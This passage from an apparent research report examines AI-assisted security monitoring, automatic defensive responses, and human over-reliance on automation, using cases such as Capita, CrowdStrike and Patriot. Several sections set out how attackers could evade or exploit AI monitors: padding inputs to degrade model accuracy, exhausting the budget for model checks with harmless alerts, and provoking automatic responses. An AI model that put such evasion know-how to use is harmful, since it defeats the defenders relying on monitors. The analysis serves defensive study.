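The assistant saved its three main users an estimated 30% to 50% of their time, based on the analysts' own guesses about how long cases took before. Two of them closed cases faster than they had estimated for manual work, with medians of 8 and 10 minutes. The third took a median of 21 minutes, having estimated 8 minutes for a routine case and 20 to 30 for a complex one by hand. Analysts chose which cases to give the assistant, and nobody independently checked the closed ones, so the study cannot show how many attacks the assistant helped them catch or caused them to miss.

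*ContextBuddy* (Singh and Baruwal Chhetri, 2025) reports a much smaller experiment with 13 participants who were not security experts. An assistant that suggested useful background information improved their accuracy by 21% and cut their time per alert by 24%.

### Does a model tire?

These systems show no sign of a vigilance decrement, although none of the tests was designed to find one. Begimher and colleagues ran their test ten times over two weeks, and the results typically varied by one to three percentage points. Canale repeated one triage run on 169 alerts and got the same verdict every time, though Gemini 4 sometimes gave different answers to the same alert. Wei and colleagues' system starts each alert without memory of the previous ones, so alerts late in a shift are no harder for it than early ones.

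With these systems, a heavy load of alerts causes delay and expense rather than inattention. At 152 seconds per alert, Wei and colleagues' system would need 42 hours to process 1,000 alerts, so at least two copies would have to run at once to finish within a day. Tsegai and colleagues' system costs about 11 cents per alert. It would have cost about $18,000 on the day the supercomputing center received 164,000 alerts, unless software had grouped the alerts first.

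The closest thing to fatigue in an AI system is its decline in performance on long inputs. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models and found that longer inputs made their answers worse even when they could repeat the relevant facts exactly. In one case, accuracy fell by 24%. *LongGuard* (2026) tested 15 programs that screen text for unsafe content. As the text grew longer, they missed more unsafe material but recognized safe material just as well as before.

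Newer models handle long inputs better, but their accuracy can still fall. *From Alerts to Intelligence* (2025) cites a test in which the accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fell from 98% to 70% as the input grew from about 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, or pieces of words. In Jajodia and colleagues' longer investigations, GPT-4o exceeded its input limit in 11 of 25 cases unless the system summarized the evidence first. GPT-5 never exceeded its limit, but without summaries its score on recordings of computer memory fell from 76% to 65%. An attacker could lengthen the record a model must read by generating a lot of harmless activity, so a system should limit how much the model reads at once.

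Accuracy can also shift over months as software and attacks change. Canale trained a malware detector on three months of data, with a threshold meant to give false alarms on 0.1% of harmless files. In two of the next 11 months, the actual false alarm rates were 0.35% and 0.62%.

Such changes could give an attacker a reason to wait even if the monitor never tires. Canale's detection system treated a program's first appearance on the network as suspicious, but gave this less weight when new programs were common. When employees installed 300 harmless new programs a day, the system found only 5% of attacks that used new malicious programs, down from 70%. A separate program that examined each new file found 95% of these attacks. Without that second check, an attacker might do better to strike during a large software rollout than in the middle of the night.

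## Automatic responses that act without waiting for a person

Responding to a possible attack takes four steps: detecting it, assessing whether it is real, authorizing a response and carrying it out. Speeding up one step helps little if another takes days. For example, an AI system that sorts security alerts in minutes gets them sooner to whoever is allowed to act, but it doesn't speed up authorizing the response or carrying it out.

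### Fifty-eight hours at Capita

In 2025 the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million over an attack two years earlier. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) gives the times:

- 07:52, 22 March 2023: An employee's computer downloaded a malicious file.
- 08:00: Security software raised a high-priority security alert.
- 12:21: The intruder logged in to another machine with a powerful administrator account.
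- 18:07, 24 March: Capita's SOC cut the first computer off from the network.
- 17:26, 29 March: The intruder began copying data, which in the end covered about 6.7 million people.
- 00:22, 31 March: The intruder began deploying ransomware.

Instant detection would have saved eight minutes out of more than 58 hours. If the software had taken an hour to notice the file, but the SOC had isolated the computer ten minutes later, the intruder would have lost access to it more than three hours before they actually reached the administrator account.

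The reason for the 58-hour delay is less clear. Capita said its SOC could not disconnect the laptop immediately and had to raise a ticket to have it removed, which would mean the delay came from authorizing the removal or carrying it out. But the SOC had met its one-hour target for fewer than 30% of such alerts in every month since November 2022, so this one may have been waiting for someone to assess it. Capita also said its software had automatically stopped the malicious process. The ICO replied that the process had already run long enough to download two hacking tools.

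Capita probably did not need automation, since a person who met the one-hour target would have been in time. Other intruders are faster. The notice cites an estimate from the security company CrowdStrike that intruders take just under two hours on average to spread from the first machine. Sixteen comparable monitoring services promised response times ranging from 15 minutes to four hours.

### Containment in two minutes

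Software can contain an attack by isolating a machine (blocking all its connections except those to security tools), disabling an account so that a stolen password stops working, or blocking traffic to an address from which the intruder sends commands. These actions work best together, because disabling an account does not stop a malicious program that is already running, and isolating one machine does not stop an intruder from using a stolen password on another.

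Microsoft describes a 2026 attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, in which Microsoft Defender isolated a computer 128 seconds after the first alert. Defender spent 102 seconds assessing the evidence and choosing a response, 14 starting it and 12 carrying it out. It didn't have to wait for authorization, because QNET had given it in advance by leaving the feature switched on.

The 128 seconds may leave out part of the attack. Microsoft says in one passage of its account that the user opened the malicious file between 08:30 and 09:22, before the first alert at 09:23, but in another that the user opened it at about 09:23. Microsoft also chose which case to publish. It has claimed that stopping a ransomware attack takes three minutes on average.

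There is less evidence on how often automatic responses act wrongly. Microsoft says it keeps the threshold for isolation at 99% precision, meaning that 99 of every 100 machines it isolates are really under attack. The QNET account doesn't include a count of actual mistakes, and precision does not measure how many attacks Defender left alone because the evidence fell below the threshold.

Several precautions limit the harm from a mistake. Microsoft tests new detectors in audit mode, then releases them gradually. Isolation ends automatically after a set time, though staff can end it sooner, and customers can exempt particular machines and accounts.

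### How sure a system should be

The formula used earlier for launching missiles also applies to smaller decisions. Let p be the probability that an attack is real, W the loss from acting when it is not, and D the extra loss from waiting for a person when it is. The system should act at once when

p > W/(W + D).

This assumes that the person would eventually decide correctly. The table applies the formula to invented but plausible costs.

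| Action | Loss if wrong (W) | Extra loss from waiting (D) | Act at once if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop, Tuesday noon | $100 | $300 | 25% |
| Isolate a laptop, Sunday | $100 | $9,900 | 1% |
| Isolate a payment server, Sunday | $90,000 | $30,000 | 75% |
| Erase a laptop, Sunday | $5,000 | $9,900 | 34% |
| Erase a laptop already isolated, Sunday | $5,000 | $50 | 99% |

The laptop's threshold is lower on Sunday because a person would take longer to respond. A defender who lets software act on weaker evidence when the staff are away can therefore remove much of what an attacker gains by striking on a weekend. Microsoft's 99% is far stricter than either laptop threshold, perhaps because one setting has to serve many customers whose machines differ in importance. But 99% is an average over all isolations, so the threshold for triggering one could be well below it.

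Being able to undo an action lowers W, because the harm largely stops when someone notices the mistake. Having a reversible action available also makes irreversible ones less urgent. Once software has isolated the laptop, little more can go wrong while a person decides whether to erase it, so the threshold for erasing it automatically rises from 34% to 99%. However, reversing an action does not always reverse its harm. A hospital can reconnect a wrongly isolated machine within minutes but cannot undo the harm from a treatment missed while the machine was offline.

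### The CrowdStrike outage

Security software needs deep access to a computer to stop an attack, so a fault in it can crash the computer. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a routine update to help its Falcon software recognize new attack methods. The update crashed more than 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024), and disrupted airlines, banks and health services. By comparison, the 2021 criminal attack on Kaseya reached up to 1,500 businesses.

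The main fault was that the new detection rules expected 21 inputs, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20 (The Hacker News, 2024). CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the outage.

The crashes came from a faulty update, not from Falcon mistaking something for an attack. A stricter threshold for acting would therefore not have helped, but a slower release would have. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of the machines and waited for them to restart, about 85,000 would have crashed. But a slow release also delays protection against new attacks, so a defender has to decide separately how fast its software may act and how fast it may be updated.

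### Patriot in 2003

Missile-defense crews may have only seconds to respond. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper, lists the US Navy's Phalanx guns and Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot missiles among weapons that can select and engage targets without a person under set conditions. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, explains that the system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

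During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait. The system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and launched a missile in self-defense. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

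A person therefore approved this shot. The British inquiry blamed a long series of weaknesses. The software's description of an anti-radiation missile was too broad, and the crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they knew little about other aircraft nearby. The Tornado's identification transponder, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably lost power without warning the pilots.

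Commanders then tried to add a human check by keeping the launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode, so that it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. In April the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare, but the first available launcher fired automatically, and its missile hit a Navy F/A-18. A Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database reports the military's simpler finding that operators at two batteries and a command center all mistook the jet for a missile.

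The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, blamed Patriot's shootdowns of friendly aircraft on unreliable identification equipment, poor data sharing between air-defense systems, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited much heavier missile attacks. During the Iraq campaign, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions, while only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened the areas Patriot was defending. Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft about once in 20,500 missions, but these mistakes were two of the 11 American engagements, or 18%. Because attacks were so rare, even a very low error rate meant that a large share of the engagements were mistakes, as also happens with security alerts.

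The type of threat Patriot thought it had detected also mattered. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives figures that imply ten engagements of supposed ballistic missiles, nine of them correct, and one of a supposed anti-radiation missile, which was the Tornado. Eleven cases are too few to estimate error rates, but they suggest that permission to fire automatically should depend on the type of threat. The British inquiry likewise thought the criteria for anti-radiation missiles should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have.

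Several later assessments blame the system's development more than its crews. Hawley calls the root problem "undisciplined automation," in which designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people without checking whether people can do it. Ding (2024) similarly argues that the way armed forces develop such software sets its users up to fail.

Patriot's automation also served its purpose, since none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without permission, even in self-defense. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to ask permission. No more missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the restriction might have caused.

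### When both sides react quickly

The economist Thomas Schelling asked in 1958 whether fear of surprise attack could push two countries into a war that neither wanted. His model, as it appears in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), gives each side a value of 1 for peace and 0 for a war that both start at once. A successful surprise attack is worth h, which is less than 1, and suffering one is worth −h. P is the probability that the other side attacks when it should not, through error or irrationality.

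If a country waits, it gets peace with probability 1 − P and suffers a surprise attack with probability P, for an average of (1 − P) − Ph. If it attacks, it gains h with probability 1 − P and otherwise gets 0, for an average of (1 − P)h. Waiting is better when

P < 1 − h.

With h = 0.5, each side should wait as long as the other's P is below 50%. If both sides are below that limit and know it, neither has a reason to attack first. Fear therefore does not build on itself in this version, whereas Schelling had expected each side's worries about the other's worries to increase it.

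Fear can build on itself when each side depends on an imperfect warning system. A frightened country demands less evidence before it strikes, which makes a mistaken strike more likely and gives its opponent reason to demand less evidence too. Suppose, as a simplification, that each side's chance of striking by mistake is 1% plus k times the other's chance. Both chances settle at 1%/(1 − k), which is 2% if k is 0.5 and 10% if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, they never settle. In Schelling's more general model, the two sides' reactions settle only if the product of their strengths is less than 1.

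Automatic retaliation on both sides is dangerous for this reason. It leaves no time to discover that a warning was false, and each side knows this about the other. Automatic protection, such as a network isolating its own computers, gives nobody else a reason to attack even if it happens by mistake, so k is close to zero. Protection also reduces what a surprise attack can gain. If it lowers h from 0.8 to 0.3, the limit on P rises from 20% to 70%, so each side can tolerate much more doubt about the other.

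A defensive system can look threatening because an opponent may suspect that its owner plans to strike first and then use it to stop a weakened retaliation. Even aiming a defensive weapon can provoke an attack. In one 2003 incident, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which responded by bombing a radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*.

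Schelling found that if two equally trustworthy countries had to have identical warning systems, they would do best with none, provided that attacking by surprise was worth less to them than peace. He also suggested that a rich country might pay to improve its opponent's warning system. If both sides' forces could survive an attack, as submarines at sea can, neither would need to react quickly to what might be a false alarm.

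### Perimeter

The Soviet Union tried to remove the need for haste in another way. Its Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, made it possible to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack had killed the country's leaders. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, said that the leaders first had to switch it on in a crisis. It then monitored Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions and checked whether its links to the high command still worked. If it detected explosions and the links were dead, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that, while in flight, would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles.

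By this account, Perimeter automated detection and much of assessment but left authorization to junior officers whom the leaders had empowered in advance. Yarynich argued that the system made war by mistake less likely, because a leader who doubted a warning could switch it on and wait. But the Soviet Union kept it secret, so it could not deter an American attack on the leadership. It is also unclear whether officers who had lost contact with everyone above them would have felt free to refuse to launch.

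### Provoking the defense

An attacker who knows what triggers an automatic response can set it off deliberately to cause harm. Schelling mentions work by Arthur Lee Burns on how a third country might start a war between two others with an attack whose source was unclear. The same trick is far easier in a computer network. If software disables any account after a series of suspicious logins, an attacker with a list of employees' names can lock out the whole staff, including the security team.

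An intruder could also plant malicious files on a shop's payment servers on its busiest day of the year. The software would isolate the servers and stop the sales, even if the intruder had no way to shut them down directly. Because the servers were in fact compromised, the response would count as a success in a measure of precision. The attacker can therefore trigger the response when it does the most harm, which is a timing advantage even against a defense that runs constantly.

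Limiting automatic responses creates new openings for attackers. A company could let software isolate at most 20 machines an hour without a person's approval, but an attacker could use up that allowance with decoys before starting the real attack. The company could exempt its most important servers, but an intruder would then try to hide on them. For those servers, it may be safer to use a narrower response, such as blocking one suspicious connection while the rest continue to work. The security team also needs accounts that the software cannot disable.

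### Permission in advance or at the time

People who authorize a response in advance still make a decision, but they have time to think and can test the rule on past cases. An automatic response also works at 3 a.m. on a holiday. Even Hawley, who had warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode since 1992, accepts that a mass missile attack would overwhelm operators who had to approve each shot. But nobody can foresee every case, and Patriot's rules did not allow for a descending friendly jet with a broken transponder.

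A person deciding at the time may know something the rules leave out, but this helps only if that person has time, independent information and enough skill to disagree. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and little information about other aircraft nearby. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever its official mode. He adds that the American requirement for "positive human control" has never had a clear definition and can mean little more than someone sitting at the controls.

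Weapons with a human operator also hit friendly aircraft. In March 2026, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during fighting with Iran, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) initially blamed Kuwaiti air defenses. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* later described reports, unconfirmed by the military, that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot had fired on all three.

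Shortly before that incident, the US Defense Department under Pete Hegseth clashed with the AI company Anthropic, according to New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. The department wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use in weapons that select and attack targets without a person. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants weapons to be certified before the military buys them. It argues that design largely determines whether operators can oversee a weapon in the field, so better training cannot make up for a poor design.

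The cost formula and the risk of provocation together suggest where to give permission in advance:

| Response | Who should decide | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate an ordinary computer | Software, at once | Waiting costs more than a mistake |
| Isolate an essential server | A person, with software acting after a few minutes of silence | An attacker may want it offline |
| Intercept a ballistic missile | Software, if it rarely mistakes aircraft for missiles | A person may be too slow |
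| Fire on a possible aircraft | A person with independent information | A mistake kills friendly crews |
| Strike another country | A person, using forces that can survive while they wait | A mistake may start a war |

The few minutes' wait in the second row gives an analyst time to object, and the defense acts automatically if no one does. The wait helps only if the attack takes longer than that. In some of the ransomware cases described earlier, encryption began less than five minutes after the break-in.

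## What people still have to decide when machines keep watch

Giving an analyst a few minutes to object to an automatic response helps only if the analyst uses them to check whether the software is right. An analyst who has seen it make the right decision all night may not check.

Supporters of AI monitoring argue that it removes the poorly guarded hours that attackers wait for, because a model handles a security alert the same way at 3 a.m. on Christmas Day as at noon on a Tuesday. It may also be more accurate than a person in a hurry. Begimher and colleagues compare their agent's detection rate of 97.1% with 85% to 90% for experienced analysts under time pressure. However, they took the analysts' range from unspecified operational data and did not give people the same test.

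Skeptics reply that people must still believe the warning, authorize a response and repair the fault. The people who do this go home, take leave and get used to software that is nearly always right. In the Christmas Day attack, for example, Darktrace's software raised alerts, but the security team did not act on them.

Both sides can be right. Suppose human monitors detect 80% of attacks by day and 50% at night, while an AI monitor detects 90% at any hour. Staff respond in time to 90% of detected attacks by day and 50% at night. In the last row of the table, software stops 80% of detected attacks and leaves the rest to the staff.

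| | Attacks that succeed by day | Attacks that succeed at night |
|---|---|---|
| People watch and respond | 28% | 75% |
| AI watches, people respond | 19% | 55% |
| AI watches, software handles most responses | 12% | 19% |

When AI monitors and people respond, fewer attacks succeed at any hour, but an attacker still nearly triples the chance of success by waiting for night. Most of that advantage disappears only when software also handles most of the responses. The remaining advantage depends on how often the defense needs a person and how well that person decides.

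### Over-reliance on software that usually works

The founding experiments on over-reliance came from aviation research. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested 24 adults on a simple flight simulation. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while software watched four gauges and corrected faults. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. The software always caught 14 of them for some people and nine for others, and for the rest it alternated between the two. Everyone knew the software was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

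People whose software alternated in reliability soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed. Those whose software was steady in reliability did much worse from the second ten-minute period onward. Surprisingly, people who saw seven failures every ten minutes did no better than people who saw two, but each of these groups had about six people, so only a large difference would have been visible.

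The researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes. People who were used to steady automation then improved but still caught fewer faults than the others.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes a similar pattern among 40 people. But when watching the gauges was their only task, they detected failures very well, and the software's reliability made no difference. They were still able to watch the gauges, but when they had other work, they attended to that instead. In the 1992 experiment, the researchers had told participants to concentrate on the other tasks, much as a manager might tell analysts to leave routine alerts to the AI.

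People make similar mistakes with AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20%. Among very experienced radiologists it fell from 82% to 46%.

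In Bono's trial of Microsoft's email agent, analysts often accepted the agent's mistake when it cleared a malicious email. But when it wrongly called an email malicious, they made the same mistake 54% of the time, compared with 48% for analysts without the agent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Each analyst's 25 emails included 19 that the agent had correctly cleared and one that it had wrongly cleared. By Bono's figures, seeing the agent's verdicts produced, on average, about four more correct answers on the 19 and 0.29 more misses on the one. Analysts therefore avoided about 14 false alarms for each extra attack they missed, which is worthwhile only if a missed attack does less harm than 14 false alarms.

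*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found over-reliance and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the answers, and the evidence of over-reliance was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. But Bono's analysts and the radiologists were also professionals doing familiar work, so expertise does not reliably protect against it.

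Effort also affects whether people correct an AI's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to do so when it took extra work.

### Distrust after false alarms

People can also trust a machine too little. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, 138 students worked on a demanding task while alarms went off, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. People in such experiments tend to match how often they respond to how often the alarms are true.

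Matching works poorly when attacks do great harm. If 25 of 100 alarms are real and a guard answers 25 at random, the guard will catch only about six of the 25 attacks. In the earlier cost-loss example, where a response costs 1 and an unanswered attack costs 50, the total would be about 960, compared with 100 for answering every alarm. In later laboratory experiments, people ignored far fewer alarms when they could check whether an alarm was valid, but the benefit depended on how much other work they had.

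*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives a deadly example of people distrusting a machine. By its account, the combat system of the American warship Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

An AI monitor that removes most false alarms should make people more likely to believe the warnings that remain. But its record of accuracy also makes them more likely to trust it when it dismisses a real attack.

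### What security staff fear

In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 analysts, engineers, managers and others who work in security operations centers (SOCs) at 17 organizations. All had used language models. Earlier studies had recorded many complaints about false alarms, but one security chief in this study said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." In almost all of the interviews, participants rated over-reliance on the models as the greatest of five risks, above invented facts, bias, declining performance and data leaks.

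A few of the 25 admitted they did not always check a model's output. One manager expected the habit to spread. People would skip a review because the tool had been working well, then skip another, until the model was making most of the decisions without anyone having chosen to let it.

The practitioners blamed inexperience, habit, time pressure, exhaustion, persuasive but wrong explanations, and a weaker sense of responsibility when a machine shares the decision. Exhaustion and time pressure are probably worst on understaffed shifts, so an attacker may still benefit from striking then, even if the analyst on duty only has to approve the software's verdicts.

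Analysts disagreed about automatic responses. One thought them too risky, while another thought delay was the greater risk, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees was already using a language model on "impossible travel" alerts, which flag logins from places too far apart for one person to have travelled between them in the time.

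A majority wanted models to err toward false alarms and leave the final check to people. That would bring back some of the workload that automation was supposed to remove, and some of the distrust. Most had not put their preferred safeguards in place. Nearly all mentioned systems that look up an organization's own records before answering, but only one reported using one.

Thurner and colleagues collected opinions, not counts of missed attacks. The researchers themselves also put over-reliance on the list of risks, which may have made it seem more important. Bono's trial is better evidence that over-reliance is a real problem, but neither study shows how often it lets an attacker into a real company.

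### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

A correct warning can still wait months for someone to repair the fault. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to its models so that they can find flaws in important software. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. By 2 November the project had produced 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic's public ledger listed 7,349. After removing duplicates and withdrawn reports, Garrity counted 5,276:

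- 217 had a fix.
- 4,866 had gone to the people who maintain the software, but the ledger showed no fix.
- 193 had not yet gone to the maintainers.

Two months earlier, the ledger had shown 202 fixes and 2,096 reports waiting with maintainers, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Over the next two months, the number waiting more than doubled while the number of fixes rose by 15.

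People slow the process at more than one point. In October, Anthropic said it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws by hand and was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings." It had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, which speeds up delivery but leaves the checking to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. He examined 34 and found that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor ones.

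The ledger in some respects makes the backlog look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Anthropic also did not update the ledger from May until early September, so some fixes may be missing.

Most of the flaws may never cause harm. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. If the same share applied to the 4,866 unfixed reports, attackers would use about 22 of them. Attackers choose which ones, so maintainers don't know which reports can wait.

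In Axelrod and Iliev's model, an attacker should use a flaw soon if someone else is likely to find and fix it. Finding flaws with AI therefore pushes attackers to act sooner only if the flaws are then repaired. If a reported flaw goes unrepaired for months, an attacker who also knows of it can keep waiting for a better occasion.

### Moments an attacker could still choose

Continuous monitoring leaves several moments when a defender is weaker than usual. Attackers have clearly exploited some of them, while others are conjecture.

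| Moment | What has happened | Did an attacker choose it? |
|---|---|---|
| The people who must act are away | Thieves robbed Bangladesh's central bank across a weekend and a foreign holiday | Probably |
| The monitor is down | Hamas knocked out border cameras at the start of its 2023 attack | Yes, Hamas caused the outage |
| An update is under way | An update to a Shin Bet system delayed a notice to the police by four hours that night | No evidence of this |
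| Many new programs arrive at once | Detection of new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5% in Canale's simulation | Conjecture |
| The budget for AI checks runs out | Accidental floods of alerts have overwhelmed SOCs | Conjecture |
| Leaders or owners change | In a Semperis survey, 60% of attacks followed a merger, layoffs or a similar event | Unknown, because the survey had no comparison group |

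Over-reliance on software makes an outage more dangerous. Suppose people catch 80% of attacks when they watch without help, but after a year with software that catches 99%, they catch only 40% of the attacks it misses. Together, the people and the software catch 99.4%. If the people still catch only 40% during an outage, they catch half as many attacks as they would have if they had never had the software. Parasuraman's participants improved somewhat once their software stopped, so the real drop might be smaller, but they had used it for only a few sessions.

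Checks by a language model cost money, so an attacker could exhaust the budget for them. Tsegai and colleagues report that their system costs 11 cents per alert, and at that rate $1,000 a day pays for about 9,000 checks. An attacker who set off 10,000 harmless alerts in the morning could leave people to check the afternoon's alerts themselves. Grouping similar alerts before the model reads them would make this much harder.

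An attacker also has to know when the defender is weak. Holidays are public and companies usually announce mergers, but an outsider can seldom see an update schedule or a spending limit. Nights and holidays may therefore remain the easiest times to exploit, even if the defender is no longer weakest then.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Giving staff authority in advance lets them act when a senior person is away. In 1980 the US Strategic Air Command could order bomber crews to start their engines without waiting for the president, whereas Capita said its security operations centre had to raise a ticket to disconnect one laptop. These cases show that advance permission can save time, but they do not show how many mistakes it causes. It also helps to decide beforehand who is accountable, an issue that worried one of the security chiefs Thurner and colleagues interviewed.

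Delegated authority is useless while the person holding it is asleep, so someone on duty must always have it. Experiments support rotating the officers who hold it only indirectly. They found that rest restores people's ability to spot rare signals, but did not test whether it improves decisions about shutting down a server or waking a minister.

Work can also rotate between people and software. In another experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, 24 adults did flight tasks by hand for ten minutes, mostly had software do one of them for the next ten, and then did that task by hand again. They showed no lasting loss of skill. This gives some support to having analysts regularly sort a share of alerts by hand, although we can infer little about the effect of a year of automation from ten minutes of it.

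Drills could include planted AI mistakes so that analysts learn the AI can fail. This may not be enough on its own, because in the 1992 results, people who saw frequent failures at a steady rate still became complacent. Varying the number of planted mistakes might work better, since people were less complacent when the software's reliability alternated.

The evidence for training is suggestive at best. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants answered, usually received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public. They changed them more often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively (8.5% against 4.6%), while the public's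 rate was almost the same either way.

The cadets' education in AI might explain this, but so might their greater skill at the task, since people who can identify the aircraft themselves have less need of advice. In practice rounds, the cadets correctly identified 77% of the aircraft and the public 52%, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Explaining each warning can help or harm. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarizes earlier research, reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. In Bono's trial, the wrongly cleared emails came with plausible reasons for thinking them harmless. A link to the login record an analyst needs to check a warning may therefore be more useful than a well-written explanation.

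Having people decide before they see the AI's advice also reduces over-reliance, according to the same summary. Some over-reliance remains, though. Kahn's participants all answered first, and the members of the public among them still followed wrong AI advice in 9% of the easier trials. Deciding first also uses up much of the time the AI saves, so a SOC might reserve it for decisions about essential systems. Banstola and colleagues took milder precautions in their university SOC, giving their assistant only to experienced analysts, making its use voluntary and telling them not to treat its output as authoritative. The analysts changed about a third of its verdicts, but the study had no comparison group without these precautions.

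Designs that don't require quick decisions avoid some of these problems. More time may not make people better judges of a machine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) notes that some experiments found more reliance on automation under time pressure and others found less. But a design that allows more time can reduce the harm from people's mistakes. A company that can restore its systems from offline backups loses less if an analyst wrongly dismisses a warning on Christmas Day. However, it has to maintain and test those backups all year, and they cannot undo the theft of data.
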